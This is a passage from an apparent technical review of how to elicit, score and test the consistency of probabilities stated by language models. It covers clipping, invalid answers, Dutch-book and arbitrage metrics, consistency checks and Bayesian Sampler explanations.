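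Qwen3-32B's stated probabilities, taken at face value, had at most 12 distinct values on each of four classification datasets. Averaging produced at least 630 per dataset. On a set of movie reviews, a user who wanted 98% accuracy had to discard 39.7% of the answers when using the face values and 28.1% when using the averages. Averaging barely changed calibration (ECE went from 0.235 to 0.234) and raised AUROC only from 0.661 to 0.670.

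Averaging is still useful for studying interventions, because rounding can hide their effects. Suppose a model's tens digit is 9 with probability 0.9 and 8 with probability 0.1, and the units digit is always 0. If steering changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the most likely answer is still "90%", but the average falls from 89% to 86%.

A third option is to ask the model for several estimates with weights. In one of Jhang's examples, a model estimated the probability that a man described as a keen birdwatcher was a truck driver who belongs to a birdwatching club. Its five estimates were 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted mean is 1.925%, almost the same as the 2% it gave when asked for a single number.

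Jhang then separated the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them. Compared with a prompt that asked for five estimates without weights, asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points on the Bayes' rule problems and by 2.05 on problems that combined the rates of two groups. It also widened the gap between answers to equivalent positive and negative wordings by 3.88 points. Once a model had given its estimates and weights, using the weights instead of a plain average changed the error by less than 0.1 points. The extra error therefore came from the request itself, and ignoring the weights afterwards doesn't remove it.

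The effect of the format also depended on the model. In one test, models learned that an event had happened and then had to give its probability, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one number raised the error of gpt-oss-120b by 10.7 points and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 4.2 points. The five estimates come from a single reply, so their spread doesn't show how much the answer would vary if the model were asked again.

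### Answers of 0% and 100%

A probability of 100% has infinite log-odds, and if the claim is false, it also receives an infinite logarithmic penalty, since −ln 0 is infinite. One such mistake makes the average penalty infinite, even over thousands of questions. Experiments on new evidence have a similar problem, because any move to or from 0% or 100% is infinite in log-odds. The Brier score stays finite because its penalty for a single answer is at most 1.

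Researchers usually handle extreme probabilities by clipping them. Clipping to 1–99%, for example, replaces every probability below 1% with 1% and every one above 99% with 99%. Log-odds then stay between −4.60 and 4.60, and the logarithmic penalty is at most 4.61.

Whether the log score reveals overconfidence can depend on how far the stated probabilities are clipped. Suppose a model states 100% for 100 answers and gets 95 of them right. Its log score is infinite without clipping, 0.240 with probabilities clipped to 1–99%, and 0.199 with probabilities clipped to 5–95%. A calibrated model that stated 95% each time would also score 0.199, so the log score with 5–95% clipping doesn't distinguish the two models.

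*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) proves that, when scoring clips stated probabilities to a fixed range, stating the true probability still gives the best expected score if it lies within that range, and otherwise the nearest bound does. For example, if an event has a true probability of 0.2% and the clip is 1–99%, answers of 0%, 0.2% and 1% all get the same score because each is scored as 1%.

Clipping also affects measures of logical consistency. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) compared each model's direct answer with the same probability computed from its other answers, and measured the gap in log-odds. Depending on the model, 6.6% to 9.6% of answers were at or beyond the clipping bounds of 1% and 99%.

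| Clip | Largest possible log-odds | Log score of the model that always says 100% | Average gap for Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–99.9% | 6.91 | 0.346 | 0.371 |
| 1–99% | 4.60 | 0.240 | 0.255 |
| 5–95% | 2.94 | 0.199 | 0.206 |

The conclusions of Potash held at every clip level. But the same answers gave 0.371 at one clip level and 0.206 at another, and a reader who found those numbers in two different papers might think the second paper's model was much more consistent. A published log-odds result is therefore hard to use without its clip level and the share of answers that clipping changed.

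A tight clip can also hide the errors that matter most. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2026), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, asked Qwen models to estimate the risk of death for 500 coronary care patients. When they added 20 example patients to the prompt, the average log score of the 14-billion-parameter model got worse, from 0.534 to 0.640. In the models they tested, the largest penalties came mainly from mistakes a doctor would want to know about, where the model gave a severely ill patient a very high risk of death and the patient survived.

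### Invalid answers

Some replies contain no usable probability at all.

| Kind of invalid answer | Example | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Out of range | "130%" | The model may be using a different scale |
| Alternatives that sum to more than 100% | 60%, 50% and 40% for three candidates for one seat | A total of 101% may only be rounding |
| Several numbers | "70–80%", or a draft number followed by a final one | The program has to choose one |
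| No number | "Quite likely", or a reply that hits the length limit | A longer limit may fix the second case |
| Refusal | "I can't predict elections" | Refusals may cluster on certain topics |

If a prompt asks for a complete set of probabilities and they add up to far more than 100%, the reply isn't a valid distribution. Many programs divide each number by the total, which makes the distribution valid but hides the error. If the probabilities come from separate prompts, each answer is valid and the excess is a logical inconsistency, which the researcher should measure.

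Dropping invalid answers without saying so can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 80% and gets 69 right, for an ECE of 0.11. After steering, it gives no number for 20 of the hardest questions, only 5 of which it had answered correctly. The other 80 answers are still at 80% and 64 of them are right, so dropping the invalid answers gives an ECE of 0. Steering seems to have corrected the model's overconfidence, although it changed none of the probabilities the model still states. This can happen in practice because strong steering can break a model's output altogether.

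*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) left out replies that its program couldn't read and a few that gave 0 to every option. It then kept only the questions to which every model gave a usable reply. This makes the comparison between models fair, but the questions it removes may be unusually hard.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) excluded every combination of model, dataset and prompt in which fewer than 80% of replies contained a readable confidence, because the readable replies might not represent the rest. Using a threshold of 70% or 90% instead changed its estimates of overconfidence by at most 0.02. *Sample What You Say* (2026), which tests whether models can sample from a distribution they describe, reports the rate of invalid replies separately.

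*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) gives the most explicit rules for reading replies. Its program reads only the last field labeled "Probability", even if that field is unreadable and an earlier one is not. Replies with several estimates must contain exactly five, each between 0% and 100%, with weights between 0 and 1. If a reply fails, the program asks the model once more, and if the second reply also fails, it records the answer as missing. The researchers revised these rules after checking the kinds of formatting errors in a trial run, but they did not look at the probabilities, so they could not have picked rules that favored a particular result.

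When answers are still missing, a researcher can calculate how much they could change the score. In the steering example, the 80 valid answers have a Brier score of 0.16. Each missing answer could have scored anything from 0 to 1, so the score for all 100 questions lies between 0.128 and 0.328. The score before steering was 0.226, so the data don't show whether the steering helped.

A single missing item can determine whether a result is statistically significant. Jhang tested whether asking for several estimates changed how far Gemini 3.8 Flash shifted its probabilities after learning an outcome. On the 89 complete items, the shift was 1.64 points larger with several estimates, a statistically significant difference. When Jhang included the 90th item and gave its missing answers the least favorable values possible, the difference fell to 1.14 points and was no longer significant.

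### From numbers to words and back

Converting replies such as "quite likely" into numbers works only if the model uses words and numbers consistently. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested this on 19 models in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*. They gave each model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for the word or short phrase that best described that probability. In a separate prompt, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. The error is the distance between the first number and the second, averaged over 150 trials per model.

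A model that always answers 50 has an expected error of 25, because numbers spread evenly from 0 to 100 are on average 25 away from the middle. A model that uses only k different numbers has an average error of at least 25/k, which it reaches by dividing the scale into k equal parts and answering with the midpoint of each. GPT-5.4 used nine different numbers, so its minimum possible error was 2.8. Its actual error was 5.0.

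GPT-5.5 had the lowest error, 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 had 6.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had 15.0. Four small models (Qwen-14B, GPT-5.4 nano, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B) had errors between 26 and 28, worse than always answering 50. For Mistral-7B, Petridis and colleagues found no stronger link between the first and second numbers than they would expect from random pairing.

Some of these failures would pass any format check because the answers are valid numbers. When asked to rate the word "impossible" and explain the rating, GPT-5.4 nano sometimes answered 50, and at least once it reversed the scale and answered 90. A quick test using words with clear meanings, such as "impossible" and "certain", can reveal a reversed scale before it distorts a calibration result.

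Even a model that uses less clear words consistently may use them for different probabilities than people do. The models put "possible" at about 51% on average, while people in earlier studies put it at about 37%. Converting a model's words to numbers with a table made for people will therefore introduce errors unrelated to the model's calibration.

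## Testing related answers against the rules of probability

Consistency tests don't need outcomes, so they work even for forecasts about 2040. If a model gives an event 50% and its opposite 70%, at least one of the numbers is wrong, whatever happens later.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The method is meant to find errors in systems whose answers people can't verify, and they tried it on chess programs, legal decisions and forecasts. The tester picks questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, collects the model's answers and checks whether the relation holds. If it doesn't, at least one answer is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. For example, to be consistent, a model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance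 of getting through the group stage.

Their forecasting results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite missed a total of 100% by more than 20 points in 10.9% of 175 pairs, and those of the older GPT-3.5-turbo did so in 52.6%. Both models had much higher violation rates on Bayes' rule, but those rates are not comparable with the ones for negation because the two tests were scored differently. Bayes' rule requires p(A given B) × p(B) to equal p(B given A) × p(A), and its score was the square root of the difference between the two sides. A difference of 0.04 was therefore enough to reach the cutoff of 0.2 for a "strong" violation, and GPT-4 had strong violations in 58.8% of cases. On negation, the difference itself had to reach 0.2. Later researchers looked for a score that works the same way for every rule.

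### One question per call

Testers normally put each question to the model in a separate call, so that it can't see its other answers. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for the probabilities of 14 events concerning a stock's return on the next trading day, such as a fall of more than one standard deviation. The answers from separate calls were inconsistent, but the inconsistency almost disappeared when one prompt listed all 14 events, probably because the model could then make the numbers fit together. Listing the events together doesn't help people who ask one question at a time. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) includes a version of its test in which all the questions share one chat, but treats it as the weaker test.

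The calls should also differ only in the question. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes from the person requesting the forecast, such as a remark about having had coffee or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Most of these notes made the answers more inconsistent with each other, sometimes by a factor of ten. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends giving the model the same role throughout, such as a weather forecaster, because there is no clear reason why its answers in two different roles should agree.

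Testers also have to use the same kind of probability throughout. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a belief about a probability from the strength of a belief. A model that writes "90%" when asked about rain expresses a belief about a probability. To measure the strength of a belief, the paper proposes a version of the true-or-false method, based on the probabilities the model gives to tokens that agree or disagree. Each kind of probability can be tested for consistency with others of the same kind, but a stated probability for rain and a token probability for no rain needn't add up to 100%.

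Hofweber and colleagues also question whether inconsistency is always a fault in the model. A base model learns to imitate text that contradicts itself, so contradictory answers may be what it was trained to produce. They argue that the demand for consistency does apply to models given further training to be truthful. The distinction matters little to someone relying on the numbers, because inconsistent numbers can't all be right in either case.

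### Twelve checks

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten checks, the first ten in the table below. The last two appear in Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. p(A) is the model's probability for A. All the examples use one consistent forecast, with a 40% chance of rain on Saturday, a 50% chance on Sunday and a 30% chance of rain on both days together.

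| Check | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | Rain on Saturday 40%, no rain on Saturday 60% |
| Paraphrase | p(A) = p(A in other words) | "Will it rain on Saturday?" 40%, "Will there be rain on Saturday?" 40% |
| Consequence | p(A) ≤ p(B) if A implies B | Rain on Saturday 40%, rain at some point in the weekend 60% |
| And | max(p(A) + p(B) − 1, 0) ≤ p(A and B) ≤ min(p(A), p(B)) | Rain on both days 30%, which is between 0% and 40% |
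| Or | max(p(A), p(B)) ≤ p(A or B) ≤ min(1, p(A) + p(B)) | Rain on at least one day 60%, which is between 50% and 90% |
| And-or | p(A) + p(B) = p(A and B) + p(A or B) | 40% + 50% = 30% + 60% |
| But | p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B but not A) | 60% = 40% + 20%, where 20% is for rain on Sunday only |
| Conditional | p(A) × p(B given A) = p(A and B) | 40% × 75% = 30%, where 75% is for rain on Sunday if it rains on Saturday |
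| Chained conditional | p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given A and B) = p(A and B and C) | 40% × 75% × 50% = 15% for rain on Saturday, Sunday and Monday |
| Expected evidence | p(A) = p(A given B) × p(B) + p(A given not B) × (1 − p(B)) | 40% = 60% × 50% + 20% × 50%, where A is rain on Saturday and B is rain on Sunday |
| Partition | If exactly one of several alternatives must happen, their probabilities add up to 1 | Saturday's rainfall: none 60%, up to 5 mm 25%, more than 5 mm 15% |
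| Nested thresholds | Passing a higher threshold is never more likely than passing a lower one | More than 10 mm 5%, more than 5 mm 15%, any rain 40% |

Rules that allow a range of answers are much easier to satisfy than rules that require two sums to be equal. If the model gives 10% for rain on both days and keeps its other answers the same, it still passes the "and" check, which allows anything from 0% to 40%, and the "or" check. It fails the and-or check, because 40% + 50% is 90% while 10% + 60% is 70%.

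Yuan and colleagues illustrate nested thresholds with an election. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so in a consistent forecast the second probability can't be higher than the first. To score a series of thresholds, they add up the sizes of any steps in the wrong direction (here, one step of 10 percentage points) and divide by the total number of steps. For partitions, they square the difference between the sum of the probabilities and 1.

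### Dutch books

Researchers need a common unit to compare violations of different rules, and several have used money. Suppose a model gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. If the model had to trade at prices equal to its probabilities, someone could sell it a 60-cent ticket on each candidate that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whoever wins. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book.

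The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when it obeys the rules of probability. Searching for the most profitable bets therefore tests all the applicable rules at once, including ones the tester didn't think of.

At fixed prices, a bettor could make unlimited money by increasing the bets, so the profit works as a score only if something limits it. Andrews and Sarkar cap the total stake at one unit and use linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the largest guaranteed profit. In one of their examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's return falling in one range, 0.3833 to the next range and 0.8167 to either. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833, which is 0.0334 too low. A bettor who splits the stake equally over three bets earns a third of that difference,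 about 0.011, whatever the stock does.

The same number is also the smallest limit we can set on the change to each answer and still make the answers consistent. Here, raising the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 is enough.

In a test of 15 models on the 14 stock events, the average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making the Mistral model's answers consistent therefore required changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points on average. These figures depend on which questions are asked, because adding questions can raise the maximum profit but never lower it.

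### The arbitrage metric

Paleka and colleagues limit the profit differently, by imagining a market maker whose prices start at the model's probabilities and change as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to r earns ln(r/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The second amount is negative when the first is positive, so trading on a single event always risks a loss. When the model's answers are inconsistent, trading on them together can remove that risk.

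Suppose the model gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite. The derivation has four steps:

1. The trader moves the two prices to r and 1 − r, which add up to 1.
2. If the event happens, the trader earns ln(r/p) on the first question and ln(r/(1 − q)) on the second, for a total of 2 ln r − ln(p(1 − q)). If it doesn't happen, the total is 2 ln(1 − r) − ln((1 − p)q).
3. The first total rises with r and the second falls, so the guaranteed profit is largest when they are equal. This happens at r = √(p(1 − q)) / (√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).
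4. Putting this r into either total gives the score:

Arbitrage = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For answers of 50% and 60%, the two square roots are √0.20 = 0.447 and √0.30 = 0.548. They add up to 0.995, which gives a score of 0.010. The trader moves the prices to 44.9% and 55.1%. For answers of 89% and 1%, the square roots are √0.8811 = 0.939 and √0.0011 = 0.033. They add up to 0.972, which gives a score of 0.057.

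Both pairs have totals 10 points away from 100%, but the second pair's score is more than five times as high. In that pair, the model gave the event a probability of 89%, which implies an 11% chance that it won't happen, but it gave the opposite event only 1%. Insurance against the event not happening would cost eleven times as much at 11% as at 1%. In the first pair, the two answers put that chance at 60% and 50%, so the price would differ by only a fifth.

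The formula also covers two other checks. For a paraphrase, the probability for the second wording replaces 1 − q, and 1 minus that probability replaces q. The conditional check uses the same substitution, with p(A) × p(B given A) as one value and p(A and B) as the other. Most of the remaining checks have no simple formula, so Paleka and colleagues compute them numerically.

Because real answers are never perfectly consistent, a group of questions counts as failed only if its score is at least 0.01. For two answers that should add up to 100%, this corresponds to answers of 50% and 60%. A much smaller discrepancy is enough when the model is nearly certain, so answers of 99% and 4% also fail, although they add up to only 103%.

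### The frequentist metric

A second metric from the same paper compares the discrepancy with the amount of noise one might expect. Imagine a forecaster who simulates the future n times and reports how often an event occurs. Even if the simulation is perfect, the reported frequency varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the negation check, the metric divides the discrepancy by the combined noise of the two answers, leaving out n:

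Frequentist = |p + q − 1| / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both answers are 0% or 100%. Paleka and colleagues set n to 400 and allow 2.58 standard deviations, the usual limit for 99% confidence. The largest value that passes is therefore 2.58/√400 = 0.129.

| Answers for an event and its opposite | Total | Profit with a capped stake | Arbitrage (fails at 0.01) | Frequentist (fails above 0.129) |
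|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 51% | 101% | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 50% and 60% | 110% | 0.050 | 0.0102 | 0.143 |
| 89% and 1% | 90% | 0.050 | 0.0571 | 0.303 |
| 99% and 4% | 103% | 0.015 | 0.0103 | 0.135 |

The profit with a capped stake depends only on the size of the discrepancy, while the other two scores also depend on where it falls on the probability scale. Researchers who care about rare events have good reason to prefer those two.

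The choice of 400 simulations sets how strict the test is and isn't an estimate of how much any real model's answers vary. A model whose answers vary more than the test allows can fail because of noise alone. To check whether this happened, the tester has to ask the same questions repeatedly.

### How often models fail

Paleka and colleagues took questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles. They used GPT-4o to combine these into groups of related questions, with 200 groups per check from the forecasting sites and 300 from the news. Each model answered every question in a separate call. The table shows the percentage of groups that failed by the arbitrage metric for o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It also shows results for GPT-4o, with step-by-step reasoning, on a separate set of questions about events up to 2028.

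| Check | o1-mini, forecasting sites | o1-mini, news | GPT-4o, events up to 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 49% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 37% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 7% |
| And | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 36% |
| And-or | 65% | 57% | 46% |
| But | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 66% |
| Chained conditional | 30% | 54% | 65% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 35% |

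The consequence and "and" checks have low failure rates partly because their rules allow a wide range of answers. The paraphrase check involves no reasoning about how events are related, yet o1-mini failed it almost as often as it failed the negation check. Much of its apparent trouble with negation may therefore come from the change of wording.

The failure rate also depends on the metric, especially for checks that involve several questions. On the forecasting-site questions, o1-mini failed the negation check about equally often by either metric (58% and 61%), but failed the expected-evidence check 47% of the time by the arbitrage metric and 69% by the frequentist one.

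Newer models still fail many of these tests. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with web search on questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. The squared error averaged 0.047 for negation pairs and 0.224 for partitions, which is equivalent to the probabilities adding up to a total about 22 and 47 percentage points away from 100%. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so most of the misses were probably smaller. The model searched separately for each question, so some of the disagreement may come from finding different articles.

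Partitions can reveal a response bias that a single pair would barely show. If a model's probabilities are all 5 points too high, an event and its opposite add up to 110%, while five alternatives add up to 125%. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found large biases in opposite directions by asking models separately whether each of three labels applied to an item, when exactly one did. The probabilities from Jev, a model built to output decisions with probabilities, added up to 114% on average, and the total was above 100% for 159 of 160 items. Token probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B added up to 71%.

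Models follow some ordering rules better than others. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that five models gave "A and B" a higher probability than A in 0% to 10% of cases. On dose-response questions, where increasing some factor should move the probability steadily in one direction, they got the order wrong in 28% to 33% of cases. Dose-response errors are weaker evidence of inconsistency, because the expected order generally depends on knowledge about the world and not on logic alone. For the law of total probability, the rule behind the expected-evidence check, Potash found about a 4.5-fold difference between the most and least consistent of seven recent models.

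Improvement on one check often doesn't carry over to others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied the ten checks to a small Qwen model before and after training it to forecast. Arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the "and" check, but results on the negation check got worse, which an average over all the checks would hide.

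### How the tests go wrong

Many apparent inconsistencies come from the questions. Suppose a tester asks whether a share price will rise tomorrow and treats "Will it fall?" as the opposite question, although the price could also stay the same. If the true probabilities are 45% for a rise, 45% for a fall and 10% for no change, a perfect forecaster's two answers add up to 90%. Their arbitrage score is 0.01005, just enough to fail the test.

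Fluri and colleagues avoided this problem in a question about women in the US Senate by pairing "over half" with "less than or equal to half", which covers an even split. Forecasting questions usually also have detailed criteria, which the opposite question must reverse correctly. For example, if an event counts only when two newspapers report it, the opposite must include the case where it happens and nobody reports it.

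The wording of a negated question can change the test result, even when the negation is correct. *JevBench* (2026) tests models that give probabilities for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. On average, their answers were consistent in 7% of tests when the negation came from a fixed template and in 42% when it was worded naturally. In 87% of the failures with the template, the model put both the original and the negated question above 50% or both below it, as if the "not" were missing. A failure rate for negation is therefore hard to interpret without examples of the wording.

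An inference can depend on a hidden assumption. Paleka and colleagues give the example of inferring that Asia will have at least 3 billion residents in 2050 from the premise that at least half of the world's population will live there. This assumes that the world's population will not fall below 6 billion, which is easy to overlook because today's population is about 8 billion. They instruct the language model that checks the questions to reject pairs that depend on such assumptions.

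Dates are another source of false alarms. If a model gives a peace agreement a 30% chance of happening by June and a 50% chance of not happening by December, the two add up to only 80%, but both answers may be right because the agreement could come between June and December. The title of one example question in Paleka and colleagues' paper asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but the question's detailed criteria count landings up to December 31, 2030. If the opposite question used only the date in the title, a landing in mid-2030 would make the answer to both questions yes. For questions that combine two events, the researchers set the deadline to the later of the two original dates.

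The rules still apply when unrelated questions are combined, but the resulting questions are so odd that the answers may be a poor guide to normal use. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030, given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows 40% by 2040. To avoid these, they had a language model rate the relevance of 2,000 possible combinations and kept the top 200 for each check.

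Testers can estimate how many flawed questions remain by reading a random sample. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write related questions and another language model screen them. The screening removed 1 of 1,581 negations, 25 of 1,587 series of thresholds and 35 of 404 partitions, which suggests that partitions are the hardest to write. The researchers then read 50 of the approved groups of each type and found no errors. With 95% confidence, the error rate for each type was therefore at most 5.8%, because if 5.8% of the groups were flawed, a sample of 50 would contain no flawed ones only about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.058)^50 ≈ 0.05). Flawed questions at that rate could explain all the violations in a test that finds them in 3% of groups, but only a small share in a test that finds them in 50%.

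A model can also pass many checks with uninformative answers. A model that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks of Paleka and colleagues. It fails only the "but" check, where 50% would have to equal 50% + 50%, and both conditional checks, where 50% would have to equal 50% × 50%, which is 25%.

Adding a partition check would catch this model too, but a model that adapts its constant to the question could still pass. In a race between three candidates, it could give each a one-third chance of winning and a two-thirds chance of losing. These answers would pass both the negation and partition checks, even if one candidate had already dropped out. So a good consistency score can't replace a comparison with outcomes, although Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately.

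## Telling unstable answers from inconsistent judgments

A model's probabilities for an event and its opposite can add up to 110% because its answers vary from call to call, or because its judgments really conflict. Averaging repeated answers helps only in the first case. If answers vary independently around a fixed center, the random part of their average shrinks with the square root of their number, so averaging 100 answers reduces it to a tenth, but the center stays the same. If the centers for the two questions add up to 110%, the averages will approach that total as the tester collects more answers. The arbitrage metric measures the size of a violation but doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

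### Related questions and repeated questions

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) tested the older models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 for both kinds of failure. It used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold", and half about politics and society, such as Britain and Greece leaving the EU. The models gave probabilities for each event, for both together, for at least one, and for one without the other. Zhu and Griffiths then combined the answers into eight sums that should equal zero, including the and-or check, p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B) − p(A or B).

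The errors followed a pattern that psychologists had already found in people. Sums that add as many answers as they subtract came out near zero. Sums that add one more answer than they subtract were too high, and those that add two more were higher still. The larger models had smaller errors on average, but none was fully consistent.

The researchers also sent each prompt five times at a temperature of 1. Answers varied most when they averaged around 50% and least near 0% and 100%. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because answers that average 2% can't vary much without going below zero. Five repeats also give only a rough estimate of how much the answers to each prompt vary.

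### The Bayesian Sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, had proposed an explanation for both patterns in people. Someone at a village fair who wonders whether they can knock a coconut off its stick remembers or imagines N throws and counts the k that succeed. Reporting k/N would often be too extreme, since a single imagined throw that hits would imply a 100% chance. The theory therefore adds β extra successes and β extra failures:

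Estimate = (k + β) / (N + 2β)

With β = 1, one success in one throw gives 2/3 instead of 100%. The extra cases represent a prior belief about probabilities in general and pull every estimate toward 50%.

The inverted U follows in three steps. Let θ be the underlying probability from which the person samples.

1. The count k has an average of Nθ and a variance of Nθ(1 − θ), as with N tosses of a biased coin.
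2. Adding β doesn't affect the variance, and dividing by N + 2β divides it by (N + 2β)². The estimate therefore has an average of (Nθ + β)/(N + 2β) and a variance of Nθ(1 − θ)/(N + 2β)².
3. The product θ(1 − θ) is largest at θ = 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%, and so does the variance.

With N = 10 and β = 1, estimates of a 50% event average 50%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Estimates of a 10% event average 16.7%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Nobody can observe θ directly, but the variance can also be written in terms of the average estimate m:

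Variance = m(1 − m)/N − β(N + β)/(N(N + 2β)²)

A larger N lowers this curve, and a larger β narrows it. Zhu and Griffiths found that larger models had lower and wider curves than smaller ones.

The theory also predicts which checks will fail. With N = 10 and β = 1, the average estimate is (10θ + 1)/12, so an underlying probability of 40% becomes 5/12, or about 41.7%. The table applies this formula to the consistent forecast from the previous section, which gave a 40% chance of rain on Saturday, 50% on Sunday and 30% on both days.

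| Check | Average answers | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 5/12 + 7/12 − 1 | 0 |
| And-or | 5/12 + 6/12 − 4/12 − 7/12 | 0 |
| But | 5/12 + 3/12 − 7/12 | 8.3 points |
| Rain on both days, Saturday only and Sunday only, minus rain on at least one day | 4/12 + 2/12 + 3/12 − 7/12 | 16.7 points |
| Conditional | 4/12 − 5/12 × 8.5/12 | 3.8 points |

Every estimate contains an extra 1/12. In the and-or check, two of these are added and two subtracted, so they cancel. In the "but" check, one is left over. These errors persist because asking again with the same N and β produces the same averages.

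Single answers can break a rule even when their averages satisfy it. Estimates for rain on both days average 33% and estimates for rain on Saturday average 42%, which is consistent with the rule that rain on both days can't be more likely than rain on Saturday. But if each answer uses a fresh sample of ten, the estimate for both days will exceed the estimate for Saturday about 24% of the time. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), by Costello and Watts, uses this kind of random variation to explain the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone.

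### A rival explanation

Costello and Watts also explain the pull toward 50%, but without assuming a prior. In their theory, called probability theory plus noise, people misremember a fraction d of past cases, counting some successes as failures and some failures as successes. If d equals β/(N + 2β), which is 1/12 here, the two theories predict the same averages for all of the checks Zhu and Griffiths used.

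The two theories make different predictions about conditional probabilities. Suppose 10% of days are frosty, and ice forms on 80% of frosty days and 5% of other days, so 12.5% of days are icy. Under the Bayesian Sampler, direct estimates of ice average 18.8%, while estimates calculated from the answers about frost, ice on frosty days and ice on other days average 22.9%. Under the rival theory, the two kinds of estimate have the same average. When Zhu, Sanborn and Chater asked 59 students questions like these, seven of the eight relevant sums differed from zero in the direction the Bayesian Sampler predicts. In a second experiment, which used less closely related weather events, these sums could not distinguish between the theories.

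The question is open for language models because Zhu and Griffiths didn't ask them for conditional probabilities. They favor the Bayesian Sampler, arguing that predicting the next word resembles Bayesian inference, but they acknowledge that one assumption behind this argument may not hold for individual tokens.

Both theories assume that the inconsistent answers come from consistent underlying probabilities. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, looked for these probabilities in Gemma 2 9B, using questions about dice. The sum of the model's stated probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 1 by 0.13 on average. This alone doesn't show that the model's judgments conflict. The sum of two estimates of a 50% event from a Bayesian Sampler with N = 10 and β = 1 differs from 1 by 0.15 on average,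 even though the average sum is exactly 1.

The researchers trained a second network to compress Gemma's final-layer activations into a short list of numbers. They required that flipping the sign of the first number turn the activations for a question into those for the opposite question. Log-odds also change sign when an event is replaced by its opposite, so they read this number as the log-odds of the event. On new dice questions, the sum of the resulting probabilities differed from 1 by 0.04, compared with 0.14 for the probabilities Gemma stated.

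Much of that improvement is built into the method, and dividing each stated probability by its pair's total was enough to reduce the miss to 0.002. The recovered probabilities were also no more accurate than the stated ones, since both had a correlation of 0.73 with the true values. Still, the second network was never given the true or stated probabilities, so the activations must contain some information about how likely the events are.

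### Separating the two with three wordings

Ku and colleagues point out that a model can break a rule because of how a question is phrased, even if it is able to follow the rule. Potash measures how much phrasing matters by asking the same questions in several ways. The test uses the law of total probability, the rule behind the expected-evidence check:

p(X) = Σ_z p(z) × p(X given z)

Here z stands for the possible states of a hidden fact that the model must infer. In one item, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the prompt gives each source's track record but not its type. Given these records, the correct probability is 25.8% that one source, a gazette, is careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so the overall probability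 of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 30.7%.

The model answers five questions about this item in separate calls: the chance that the plant closes, the chance of each state, and the chance that the plant closes given each state. The residual r is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the probability computed from the other four. If the direct answer is 40% and the computed probability is 30.7%, the residual is −0.405 − (−0.814) ≈ 0.41. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is a gap of about 2.5 percentage points.

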